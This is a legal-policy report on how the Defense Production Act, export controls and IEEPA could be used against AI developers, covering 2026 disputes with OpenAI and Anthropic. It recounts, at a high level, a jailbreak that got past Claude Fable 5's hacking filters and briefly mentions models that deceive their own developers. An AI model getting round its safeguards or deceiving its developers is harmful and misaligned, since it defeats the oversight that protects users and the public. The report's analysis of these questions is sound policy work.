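OpenAI opened the models to about 20 companies instead. Accounts differ on how much control the government had over that list. Chief executive Sam Altman told staff that officials would be "approving access customer by customer," and Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) also describes the companies as government-approved. In its announcement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI said only that it had "shared" the partners' participation with the government. It added that such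 a process should not become the long-term default because it kept the best tools from the people who needed them, including those defending computer networks.

CAISI then ran more tests, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On July 7 a source said the administration had given OpenAI the "green light," according to Axios' *Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026). That night the company announced a general release for July 9, 13 days after the limited one. A White House official denied any approval, saying "No such permission is required or granted."

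Later that month CNBC reported that the administration was deciding which companies could use the newest models, a choice Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves. In the report, reposted as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a White House official again said the government did not approve releases.

### Is this licensing?

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the government now sets the standards for new models, chooses who gets them early and decides when the public can have them, all without explicit authority from Congress. Adam Conner, who leads technology policy at the center, accepts that the executive branch may sometimes need to act against a dangerous model, but objects to it doing so in secret and through threats. OpenAI had just seen what the Commerce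 Department did to Anthropic, and could guess what might happen if it refused. Conner also worries about favoritism. For example, a president could hold up one company's model while letting a competitor's through, or make one party's national committee a trusted partner before an election and leave out the other.

The administration says that companies decide when and how to release their models, and that meetings and tests are voluntary. Some evidence supports this. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that OpenAI had been discussing GPT-5.6 with officials since before the action against Anthropic, and had expected that it might need to stagger the launch. The company had not expected officials to approve individual customers.

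By September OpenAI sounded more comfortable with the arrangement. The government reviewed the company's next major model, GPT-6 Astra, before its release on September 3. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability, meaning that with the right tools it can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. In Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026), Altman stressed that the review was voluntary, though he said OpenAI "of course did it." He called the review productive and said that working closely with government testers would become more important as models improved.

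The administration is right about the law. OpenAI could have released GPT-5.6 to everyone on June 26 without breaking any rule, because officials had sent it a request, not an order. But Conner is right about the pressure, and OpenAI's public complaint suggests the company didn't want the June restrictions. A licensing law would at least give a developer a published standard to meet, and usually a way to appeal a refusal. Under the present system, a developer can legally refuse the government's request, but has no public rules to hold the government to if it agrees.

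## What can the Defense Production Act make AI and computing companies supply?

The Defense Production Act (DPA) gives the government a strong basis for buying from the companies that build and run AI models, but a weak one for testing the models. Title I lets the president put defense orders ahead of other customers' orders, and Title III lets the president pay companies to produce things the market would not supply in time. Both are in force as of early December 2026, but most of the Act expires on December 11. In February, the defense secretary threatened a less familiar use of the Act, which was to make Anthropic supply its model without the company's limits on military use.

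### Three powers in Title I

In section 101, the U.S. Congress gave the president three powers to promote the national defense:

- Priorities: the president can require a company to perform a defense contract before its other contracts.
- Compelled acceptance: to assure that priority, the president can require any company capable of doing the work to accept the contract.
- Allocations: the president can distribute materials, services and facilities "in such manner, upon such conditions, and to such extent" as the president considers necessary or appropriate.

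The Act defines national defense as programs for military and energy production or construction, military or critical infrastructure assistance to foreign nations, homeland security, stockpiling and space, plus any directly related activity. It also includes emergency preparedness and the protection of critical infrastructure. Running a model for the Air Force easily fits this definition, as does providing computing capacity to defend power grids against hackers. Employment contracts are exempt from the priorities power, so the government can order services from an AI company but cannot order an engineer to work for that company.

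To control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, the president must also find under section 101 that the material is scarce, critical and essential to the national defense, and that the government cannot otherwise meet its needs without causing appreciable hardship. The Congressional Research Service describes this finding as a condition on all use of Title I, but the statute requires it only for this kind of general control. An order to one cloud company for one defense program would not normally require it.

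### How a rated order works

The Commerce Department's rules for these powers, the Defense Priorities and Allocations System, cover chips, software and computing services. They are in part 700 of title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations (C.F.R.). Energy has separate rules, and the Interior Department adopted a version of them in December 2026, according to Headwaters Wire's *Interior issues interim rule setting Defense Production Act energy priority procedures* (2026).

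Under the Commerce rules, the Defense Department and some other agencies can place orders with one of two ratings, DO or DX. DO orders take priority over unrated orders, and DX orders take priority over both. DX ratings are reserved for the programs that the Defense Department's leaders consider most urgent. Rated orders are routine. Federal agencies issued more than 2.5 million rated contracts and orders from fiscal year 2018 through 2024, according to government figures that Haynes Boone cites.

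A company normally has 15 working days to accept or reject a DO order, and 10 for a DX order. In an emergency, the order can set a deadline of a few hours. A company that willfully disobeys faces the same criminal penalties as one that refuses to answer questions under section 705.

The company must accept the order unless 15 C.F.R. 700.13 gives it a reason not to. It has to reject a delivery date that it cannot meet, or one that would interfere with an order of equal or higher rating that it has already accepted, but it must then offer the earliest date it can manage. A conflict with unrated customers is no excuse. The company may also refuse, as long as it does not discriminate among customers, if:

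- the buyer will not or cannot meet its regular terms of sale or payment;
- it does not supply the item or perform the service;
- it produces the item only for its own use and has filled no orders for it in the past two years;
- the buyer is another company that makes the item or performs the service itself;
- filling the order would violate another Commerce Department rule or order under the Act.

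The Commerce Department can override these grounds for refusal for a particular order. If it does not, a developer that trains models in its own data center, and has never rented out any of the chips, could use the own-use exception to refuse to rent them to the government. A developer that also runs a cloud business has less protection, because it must accept rated orders up to the quantity or share it has sold to others.

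### An order for 40,000 chips

Suppose a cloud provider has 100,000 chips, all under contract. The Defense Department sends it a DO-rated order for 40,000 of them for 180 days, starting in eight weeks.

| Customer | Rating | Chips before the order | Chips during the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer, for a training run | None | 60,000 | 20,000 |
| Other businesses | None | 25,000 | 25,000 |
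| Earlier defense contract | DO | 15,000 | 15,000 |
| New defense contract | DO | 0 | 40,000 |

The provider cannot refuse for lack of capacity, because 85,000 of its chips serve unrated customers. The rules do not specify which of those customers must lose chips. The table assumes the provider takes them all from the developer, which is simpler than moving thousands of small customers. If the developer's training run had 90 days left and its speed depended only on the number of chips, it would now need 210 days. It would complete 60 days' work in the first 180 days, at a third of its full speed, and the remaining 30 days' work at full speed.

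A DX rating would change nothing here, because the unrated customers have enough chips to fill the order. If the department wanted 90,000 chips, the provider would take another 5,000 from the earlier defense contract under a DX rating. With only a DO rating, it would have to reject the requested date and offer the earliest one on which it could supply all 90,000.

The provider could refuse if the department would not pay its normal price, or wanted custom software that the provider does not write. However, it may not charge the department more than it would charge for a comparable unrated order. At an assumed price of $2.50 per chip for each hour, the bill would be:

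40,000 chips × 24 hours × 180 days × $2.50 = $432 million

That money goes to the provider. The developer, whose model is now four months late, receives nothing from the government under Title I and would probably lose a lawsuit against the provider. Under section 707 of the Act, nobody is liable for damages or penalties "resulting directly or indirectly from compliance" with an order issued under the Act. In *Eastern Air Lines v. McDonnell Douglas* (1976), a federal appeals court set aside a damages award over airliners that arrived late during the Vietnam War, partly because military orders had taken priority. The protection would be weaker if the provider took 50,000 chips from its customers to fill an order for 40,000.

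A rated order changes who gets chips first, but does not create more of them. If the provider needed new chips to fill the order, it would pass the rating to its supplier, which would have to prioritize that purchase. But factories in Taiwan make most of the advanced chips that American companies design, and US officials cannot enforce a rated order there.

### Allocations

The allocations power is broader and much less tested. The Commerce rules describe three kinds of order. A set-aside requires a company to reserve capacity for rated orders it has not yet received, an allotment caps how much of something a company may use for a given purpose, and a directive requires a company to take or refrain from certain actions. For instance, the department could use a set-aside to make a cloud company keep 10% of its new chips free for defense work. This report later discusses whether officials could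 use the same power to keep chips away from a developer.

During the Korean War, the government used allocations to divide aluminum, copper and other materials between military and civilian factories. According to Rozenshtein's *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (2026), the first Trump administration and the Biden administration also used allocations to redirect medical supplies during the COVID-19 pandemic. James Baker, a former chief judge of the US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, has documented that the power has otherwise seen little use since Korea. Under the Commerce Department's rules, allocations are a last resort, for when priority orders cannot meet defense needs or would cause severe and prolonged disruption to normal supplies. The government could therefore plausibly require companies to set aside computing capacity, while its authority to demand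 priority for a single order is close to clear.

### The threat against Anthropic

Anthropic's contract with the Defense Department barred the use of its model, Claude, for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. But in January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that, within 180 days, all the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use." On February 24, Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and threatened to invoke the DPA if the company did not accept the department's terms by that Friday.

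Hegseth did not publicly specify what an order would require. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, wrote the day after the meeting that the legal answer depended on what the government demanded. The two main possibilities were Claude without the contractual limits and a retrained Claude. Both go further than priority access, which is how agencies usually use Title I.

The government could require Anthropic to give it priority access to the same product that other customers get. Agencies regularly use rated orders for software and IT services, so Rozenshtein considers this authority well established. But access was not in dispute, since Anthropic was already serving the department and objected only to certain uses.

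The government could argue that **Claude without the contractual limits** is the same product on different terms, because the model and its weights would not change. Under the priorities power, a company may refuse a buyer who rejects its regular terms of sale, though the Commerce Department can set that rule aside. The government could instead rely on the allocations power and its phrase "upon such conditions."

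Anthropic could reply that the limits are part of the service and that it sells Claude to no one without them, so the government is demanding a new product. Charlie Bullock, who co-wrote the Institute for Law & AI's inventory, said neither argument was "a slam dunk." Rozenshtein thinks the broad allocations language arguably favors the government.

Section 104 of Title I also helps the government. It prevents officials from using the title to make anyone assist with chemical or biological warfare capabilities unless the president or a cabinet-level official authorizes it. Congress evidently expected that officials might use Title I to demand work that a company found objectionable, and it wrote no similar exception for autonomous weapons or surveillance.

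But Anthropic has a good answer based on the purpose of these powers. Priorities determine whose orders are filled first, and allocations divide scarce supplies. Nothing suggests that the department was short of access to Claude or that other customers were blocking its access. The power to compel acceptance of a contract exists "for the purpose of assuring such priority," which is hard to connect to a dispute about permitted uses. The demand depends on a contested reading of the Act, so its legal basis is strained.

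**Forced retraining.** Even without contractual limits, Claude might refuse some tasks because of how Anthropic trained it. An order to retrain the model would look much more like a demand for a new product. The government could point out that the Act's definition of "services" includes the development of critical technology. Baker notes that the Federal Emergency Management Agency and the Department of Homeland Security have taken the view that the government can make companies accept contracts for things they do not ordinarily make. He doubts this reading because Congress should have stated such a power clearly if it meant to grant it. The Commerce rules also let a company refuse to perform a service it does not offer.

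Rozenshtein compares this demand to the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. In one of those cases, a magistrate judge in New York refused because Congress had chosen not to grant that authority. The FBI relied on the All Writs Act, a general law that lets courts issue orders in support of their own jurisdiction. The DPA expressly authorizes the government to compel companies, so the government would have a stronger legal basis than the FBI did, but a court might still object to making a company build something at odds with its own product. Retraining also raises a free-speech question that courts have not settled. An order to retrain Claude would therefore have weaker legal support than an order to drop the contractual limits.

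Anthropic kept its two limits and the deadline passed without a DPA order, so the government never had to defend any of these arguments under the Act. The Defense Department instead designated the company a supply-chain risk, a measure under government contracts law. Rozenshtein had already pointed out that the two threats were hard to reconcile, since the DPA threat assumed that the military could not do without Claude, while the other treated Anthropic as a danger to the military's suppliers.

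Rozenshtein also thought Hegseth did not need to win in court if the threat was credible enough to change a company's behavior. The threat did not work on Anthropic. Other leading developers had reportedly already accepted the department's terms for unclassified work, and xAI had also accepted them for classified work.

### Paying companies to build

Title III works through money. Its main tools are:

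- guarantees of private loans (section 301);
- direct government loans (section 302);
- purchases, commitments to purchase and subsidies (section 303).

A purchase commitment can be useful before the government spends anything. For example, if the government promises to buy a factory's output for five years, the owner can borrow against that promise. Section 303 also lets the government install its own equipment in a private plant.

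Before guaranteeing a loan, the president must find, among other things, that the activity supports something essential for national defense, that the borrower cannot get credit on reasonable terms without the guarantee, and that the guarantee is the most cost-effective, expedient and practical way to meet the need. Before using Section 303, the president must find that American industry cannot reasonably be expected to provide the capability in time without government action. Section 303 projects that together exceed $50 million for one shortfall also need an act of Congress, according to the Congressional Research Service.

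Emergency exceptions weaken these limits. The findings required for a loan guarantee do not apply during a national emergency declared by Congress or the president, and section 303 has a similar waiver. Dozens of declared emergencies are in effect at any time, so the exception, read literally, is almost always available. A court might object, though, if officials relied on an emergency unrelated to the project.

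Money is a firmer limit. Congress has appropriated at least $13.1 billion for DPA activities since fiscal year 2020, including $10 billion for the pandemic. The Defense Department has asked for about $30.4 billion for fiscal year 2027, mostly for non-AI items such as chemicals, minerals and missiles. The fund that pays for Title III can carry over no more than $750 million in uncommitted money from year to year, which is a small sum for this industry. At an assumed $30,000 a chip, it would buy 25,000 chips and leave nothing for the building or the power supply.

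Recent DPA spending has gone mainly to energy. Congress provided $1 billion for the DPA in July 2025, and the White House budget office has since assigned $910 million of it to the Energy Department, according to a budget record on OpenOMB's *Defense Production Act* page. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) lists up to $425 million for 13 coal-fired power plants, up to $75 million for a coal export terminal in California, up to $50 million for power lines in Virginia and West Virginia, and $42 million for a gas pipeline to New York.

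Critics see this as a misuse of the law. Colin Grabow of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues in *The Defense Production Act* (2026) that presidents of both parties have stretched the meaning of national defense to subsidize favored industries. But that history makes it easier for a future president to fund AI infrastructure.

Power would be the easiest of a frontier data center's needs to fund, because the president has already determined that transformers, transmission lines and other grid equipment are essential to national defense. Funding for chips would be harder to justify. The largest technology companies are buying them as fast as factories can produce them, so officials would have to explain why industry would not act without help. The case for a highly secure data center is better, because few commercial customers would pay for protection against theft by a foreign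 intelligence service, and the market may not build one in time.

A company that takes Title III money must accept the terms attached to it, and Section 303 gives the president wide discretion over the terms of a purchase. For example, in return for committing to rent a secure data center, officials could require background checks for staff, government-approved locks on the servers, inspections, and priority access to the chips in an emergency. They could also subsidize a power plant on the condition that the data center it serves meets a security standard. But companies can turn the money down, and those that can raise tens of billions of dollars privately have little reason to accept unwelcome conditions. Title III therefore clearly authorizes the government to fund the infrastructure but gives it only modest leverage over the largest developers.

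### Is the Act still in force?

Section 2004 of H.R. 6500, a stopgap spending bill, moved the DPA's expiry date from September 30 to December 11, 2026 (Congressional Record, 2026). President Trump signed the bill on September 2 (White House, *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law*, 2026). The Act was therefore in force on October 22, when Trump invoked it again, this time to increase oil production (Jeyaretnam, *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Boost Oil Production*, 2026).

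Most federal funding also runs out on December 11. In late November senators expected another stopgap funding bill lasting until February or March, according to Trapnell's *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (2026). The stopgap would extend the DPA only if Congress included a clause to do so. The five-year renewal before the House would also limit the use of Title I to a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency.

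If the Act lapses, agencies will be unable to issue new rated contracts or add ratings to unrated ones. Section 707 will still protect companies from lawsuits by customers whose orders are displaced by existing rated contracts. Haynes Boone adds that agencies could arguably keep placing rated orders under umbrella contracts rated before the lapse. A cloud company with such a contract might therefore still receive a binding order for more chips in January.

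Under a 1975 law, the president would keep one Title I power even if the rest of the Act expired. Section 101(c) lets the president prioritize orders for equipment and services that maximize domestic energy supplies. The president could still give a power plant's order for transformers priority over other orders, after finding that the transformers were scarce, critical and essential, but could not use this power to obtain chips for a defense contract.

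An order that arrives just before the Act lapses would be harder to classify. Suppose the provider with 100,000 chips receives its DO order on December 10 and has not replied when the Act lapses the next day. The Act preserves obligations "entered into" before the lapse. The department could argue that the duty to accept arose when the order arrived, while the provider could argue that it had not yet entered into anything.

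## Can export controls restrict AI models, their weights and remote access to them?

Export law clearly lets the Commerce Department restrict shipments of AI chips, and probably model weights sent abroad. Its power to stop foreigners from using a model that stays on American servers is doubtful. The department claimed that power over two of Anthropic's models in June 2026, and the company switched both off for everyone, including Americans. The statute behind the order, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), has no expiry date, so a later administration could try the same thing.

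### Items, exports and licenses

The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies ECRA through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). These mainly concern "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses. An item can be a physical product, software or "technology," which means information needed to develop, produce or use some other item. The rules cover four kinds of movement:

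- Export: a developer sends a copy of its model weights from California to a server in Ireland.
- Reexport: the server's owner sends that copy on to India.
- In-country transfer: the owner passes it to another company in Ireland instead.
- Deemed export: in California, the developer gives the copy to an engineer who is an Indian citizen on a work visa. The rules treat this as an export to India.

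Deemed exports involve a "foreign person," which broadly means anyone who is not a US citizen or lawful permanent resident (green card holder).

Whether moving an item requires a license depends first on the Commerce Control List, which gives each listed item a code and specifies the destinations that require a license. Advanced AI chips, for example, are in entry 3A090. But as Cremean points out in *AI Export Controls* (2025), American items that are not on the list are still subject to controls based on who will use them and for what. One such control, section 744.22 of the EAR, requires a license when a company knows that an item is going to the military intelligence services of China, Russia or certain other countries.

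BIS can also notify a company by letter that a specified export now needs a license. This "is informed" letter takes effect at once, without public comment, and BIS does not publish it. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, the Commerce Department has regularly sent such letters to companies selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China, usually about particular customers. A willful violation can bring 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine, which are far heavier penalties than those under the Defense Production Act.

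A separate section of ECRA on new technologies, 50 U.S.C. 4817, requires the president to run an interagency process, with public notice and comment, to identify emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The commerce secretary then sets controls on those technologies, and can start with interim controls such as a letter to one company.

None of these rules cover published material. Under section 734.7 of the EAR, software or technology is published once the public can get it without restrictions on sharing it further. The rules therefore largely don't cover open-weight models. Once a developer has posted weights that anyone may download and share, nobody needs a license to send them to China. BIS could try to act before the upload, but it would then be restraining publication, and the developer would surely object under the First Amendment.

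The department has put model weights on the control list only once. In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule created entry 4E091, which required a license worldwide for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to the law firm King & Spalding. On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). The entry stayed in the regulations until BIS removed it in November 2026.

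### The order against Anthropic

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Both use the same underlying model, which can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable was for the general public and had filters that blocked requests for help with hacking. Mythos had fewer filters and went only to a small group of organizations that defend computer networks.

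Amazon researchers soon found a "jailbreak," a way past Fable's filters, and the government learned of it. On June 12, officials called Anthropic. A source close to the company told Fox Business that the officials gave no details and asked it to pull Fable within 90 minutes (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

At 5:21 that afternoon, Anthropic received an "is informed" letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Until further notice, the company needed a license for any export, reexport or in-country transfer of either model to any country, or to any foreign person "wherever located." Lutnick warned of criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg story published by News Times.

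He did cite two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One was the power to impose interim controls on emerging technology, in section 4817(b)(1). The other was section 744.22(b) of the EAR, which lets BIS require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services covered by that section.

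Anthropic could not reliably check its customers' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone that night. Its other models stayed available.

The two sides described the jailbreak very differently. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. A senior official told Fox Business that the company's "recklessness" had left the government no choice. Administration officials also said Amazon and five other companies had unlocked the full hacking abilities of the more powerful model.

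Anthropic denied that it had refused to fix anything. The company said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) that the technique essentially consisted of asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws, which turned up a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. It later reported that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, but all eight other models that Anthropic tested, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could do that too.

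The company ran these tests itself, but they are specific enough for others to check, and the government has published nothing comparable. If the results are right, the order cut off an ability that a foreign intelligence service could already get elsewhere. Officials could still reasonably have worried that the filter had other holes, since the model behind it could do much more dangerous things than the demonstration showed.

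In a June 18 letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), two Democratic and two Republican members of Congress asked Lutnick for the facts behind the military-intelligence finding. They also asked whether the department had tested other companies' models against the same standard.

### How the controls ended

On June 26, Lutnick partly relaxed the order. Anthropic could provide Mythos to a list of approved organizations and their foreign employees, and its own foreign staff could use the model again. The list covered more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Fable stayed offline. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time," according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's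 Mythos* (2026).

On June 30 he withdrew the controls on both models, citing a new BIS evaluation of the risk that they would reach the wrong hands, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Fable returned the next day with a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks more harmless coding requests than the old one did.

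Anthropic published a set of commitments to the government. For models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, it will:

- give officials early access to the model and its safeguards, with Anthropic staff on hand to help them test both before a broad release;
- quickly tell the government about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and share its fixes for independent testing;
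- set up teams to work on government research priorities and provide a significant amount of compute.

It also promised to help write a voluntary standard for the whole industry. The early access goes well beyond what section 705 of the Defense Production Act could clearly compel. But the company made these commitments in an announcement, and nothing in them suggests a court could enforce them.

Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, defended the order before a House committee in July. He said the department had relied on its own evaluation of the risks, and that CAISI, its testing center, does that kind of assessment. He said the letter had not gone through interagency review and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026). Asked how the government could make the next developer cooperate with its voluntary testing program, Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal."

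### Weights, outputs and remote access

The order's legality depends partly on whether Anthropic would have been exporting the model's weights, its answers, or access to it.

Export controls best fit **weights sent abroad**, because weights are a file and copying them to a foreign server is an export in the ordinary sense. Rozenshtein calls the weights the actual technology item. Giving them to a foreign engineer in California would probably be a deemed export.

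Weights may not fit the EAR's definition of "technology", which has to be information for developing, producing or using some other item. Mayer Brown points out that Lutnick's letter did not name one. The definition does list "models" among the forms technology can take, but the word has been there since at least 1996 and was not written with AI chatbots in mind. A new control list entry for weights could fix this by specifying what BIS wants to control. BIS has already written one such entry, though it never enforced it, so its authority to license exports of closed weights is plausible, and close to clear.

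But Fable's weights never left Anthropic's control, so a restriction on weights alone would have affected almost nobody except some of the company's foreign staff.

**A model's outputs** can sometimes be controlled technology too. Suppose a user in Russia asks an American model how to make a radar component that needs an export license, and the model gives correct, unpublished instructions. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that the law treats those instructions the same way whether an engineer or a model wrote them. The developer would be the exporter, since it decides who can use the model and what safeguards it has. It could face civil penalties even if the user had tricked the model, because civil liability does not depend on intent.

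The problem already exists on a small scale. The Law Reform Institute, a research group, asked models from four leading American developers simple questions, without jailbreaks. Every model produced information in at least one category that would probably fall under the State Department's separate controls on weapons data. The testers did not build anything to check whether the answers worked, so the result does not show how useful the information would be.

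A model writes each answer for one person, so the answer does not count as published just because anyone could have asked for it. It probably does count if it repeats information from a public website.

Controlling particular outputs is therefore plausible. Using those outputs to justify a ban on the whole model is harder, because very few requests to Fable involve controlled technology. Rozenshtein thinks the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not block the dangerous answers, which was the point the two sides disputed. The letter also required a license for the models themselves, without mentioning outputs.

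**Remote access** restrictions have the weakest legal support, although they were the main part of the order. A customer sends a question over the internet and gets an answer, while the model's weights and code stay on the company's servers. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that using cloud software remotely is not an export if the customer receives no technology or source code. Mayer Brown notes that all three opinions are still on the bureau's website.

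Anthropic could have read Lutnick's letter narrowly, as a restriction on copies of the model, but that would have been risky given the possible criminal penalties. The June 26 letter confirmed the broader reading by permitting trusted partners to "access" Mythos, as quoted in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026).

A deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* draws on a 2016 rule in which BIS explained that a theoretical chance to obtain technology is not a release, because it reveals nothing. A Fable customer does not see the model's weights or design.

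According to the essay, the government would probably respond by pointing to distillation, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has complained that Chinese companies such as DeepSeek do this. The government could argue that if a foreign laboratory can reproduce much of a model's ability through an ordinary account, giving it access amounts to handing over the technology.

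The regulations already deal with a similar problem in ordinary software. People write programs as source code, and computers run them as object code, which is almost unreadable to people. An expert can reconstruct source code from object code with enough effort. Giving a foreign person source code in the United States is a deemed export, but giving them object code is not. Harvard Law Review argues that the possibility of laborious extraction should not make model access a release, since it does not make sharing object code one.

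This answer works well for ordinary customers, but it is less convincing for a laboratory that has already extracted information by sending millions of questions. A letter that named a few such laboratories would have been much easier to defend than one broad enough to cover a Canadian accountant. Even then, BIS would have to explain why its old opinions were wrong, because the laboratory would be getting the model's answers and not the model itself. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, evidently because it thought the law had a gap here.

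### The two legal grounds

Even if access were an export, neither provision that Lutnick cited fits a worldwide ban well. Section 744.22 concerns the military intelligence services of particular countries. The government could argue that a ban limited to a few countries would be easy to evade, because a Chinese intelligence officer might open an account through Canada. But nearly any online product carries that risk, and the risk does not explain why every foreign employee of Anthropic had to lose access too.

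Section 4817 allows an interim control by letter, but only for technology that the interagency process has identified. Kessler's testimony suggests that the department skipped this step, and Congress asked about it directly in its June 18 letter. A later order could avoid the problem if the government first identified a class of models defined by technical thresholds. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could also use 0Y521, an existing temporary category on the control list, so that every developer would know what makes a model worrying.

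The legal basis for the remote-access order was therefore strained. An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued over the order on June 23, but the government withdrew the controls a week later.

### Chips and the remote use of chips

BIS has clear authority over chips, which are physical goods on the control list. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* describes May 2026 guidance confirming that the license requirement still applies when a company headquartered in China takes delivery in another country. A January rule (Federal Register, 2026) allows BIS to license some chips for China if, among other conditions, sales of the product there do not exceed half of its sales to American users.

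A rule in force since November 19, 2026 covers the remote use of chips. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a company needs a license to export, reexport or transfer advanced chips if it knows they will go into a data center that provides significant compute to companies headquartered in China or other arms-embargoed countries. The threshold for significant compute is 12 million units of processing performance, equivalent to about 760 Nvidia H100 chips at about 15,800 units each. Data centers that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a license.

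This rule has a stronger legal basis than the June order because it licenses the movement of chips, so BIS does not have to claim that renting them out is an export. BIS (2026) presents the rule as a way to stop evasion through data centers in third countries. But the rule does not appear to apply when a Chinese company rents chips that have never left Virginia, because no chip has moved abroad.

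### Can export law restrict Americans?

Export law provides no authority to stop purely domestic use of a model, so the grade for this power is "absent." When an American citizen in Ohio uses a model that runs in Virginia, nothing leaves the country and no foreign person receives anything. The rules on "in-country transfer" don't apply either, because the term means a transfer within a foreign country. BIS also cannot forbid a company to train a model in the United States with American staff.

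The June order affected Americans only because Anthropic could not distinguish them from its other customers. A developer that verified nationality at signup could have cut off foreign nationals and kept serving everyone else. It would still lose its foreign sales, and the power to block those sales gives BIS considerable influence over any company with customers around the world, including through the conditions BIS can attach to a license.

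Export controls could also put pressure on AI companies by restricting their foreign staff. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) puts the foreign-born share of technical staff at leading AI companies as high as 70%. Many foreign-born engineers are citizens or permanent residents, so the paper overstates the effect in concluding that a ban on foreign nationals would lock out most engineers. But a control that kept even a fifth of a team away from the weights could seriously delay a training run, and it would rest on the strongest part of the government's theory.

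Export controls also have little effect on foreign competitors. The day after Anthropic shut off its models, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, whose weights anyone can download and run. Graylin and Rosenwasser treat the release as a response to the order. Z.ai could not have built the model in a day, but it had time to change its advertising, and it promised customers access without borders.

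## Can the emergency economic powers law be used against an American AI developer?

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) lets the president cut an American developer off from particular foreign customers, investors and lenders, but it does not let the president stop the developer from training a model in the United States. The law also exempts "informational materials," and a developer could argue that its models, or at least their answers, fall under that exemption.

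### Threat, emergency and foreign interest

IEEPA grew out of the Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917. In 1933 President Roosevelt used that law to close the country's banks, and days later Congress extended it to peacetime emergencies. By 1977 a House committee was calling it "essentially an unlimited grant of authority," according to the Congressional Research Service's *The International Emergency Economic Powers Act*. Congress then limited the old law to wartime and wrote IEEPA as a narrower replacement for peacetime emergencies.

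To use IEEPA, a president must identify an unusual and extraordinary threat whose source is "in whole or substantial part outside the United States." A foreign laboratory training a model to attack American power grids would qualify, but a dangerous flaw in a California company's model would not by itself. In that case, the government would have to argue that the real danger was foreign hackers stealing or misusing the model. It might not have to prove this to a judge. In the 2026 tariff case, government lawyers claimed that courts cannot review a declaration of emergency at all, and the Supreme Court did not decide the question.

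The president must also declare a national emergency over that threat, and cannot use the powers for any other purpose. An existing declaration is enough if it covers the threat. President Obama declared an emergency over foreign cyberattacks in April 2015, and President Trump continued it in March 2026, according to the Federal Register (2026). An order to keep foreign hackers away from AI models could use that declaration. An order about models that deceive their own developers would need a new one, and that threat has no obvious foreign source.

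Finally, the order must concern a transaction or property in which a foreign country or foreign national has "any interest." That phrase is broad, but this requirement is the main protection for a developer's domestic business.

### What the president can order

Once these conditions are met, the president can investigate, regulate, compel or prohibit dealings in the property. The president can also block the property, which freezes it without transferring ownership, even while an investigation is still under way. The president can confiscate property only if the United States is engaged in armed hostilities or has been attacked, and only from foreigners involved in the hostilities or attack.

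The U.S. Code's *International Emergency Economic Powers* also lets the president demand reports under oath about a covered transaction "before, during, or after" it takes place. The Treasury Department could therefore ask a developer which foreign laboratories use its models and what they pay, without using the Defense Production Act.

The maximum civil penalty, before any adjustment for inflation, is $250,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. A cloud company that sold $40 million of computing time to a blocked laboratory could owe $80 million. Willful violations carry fines of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison. The law protects a company that obeys an order in good faith from lawsuits by the customers it cuts off.

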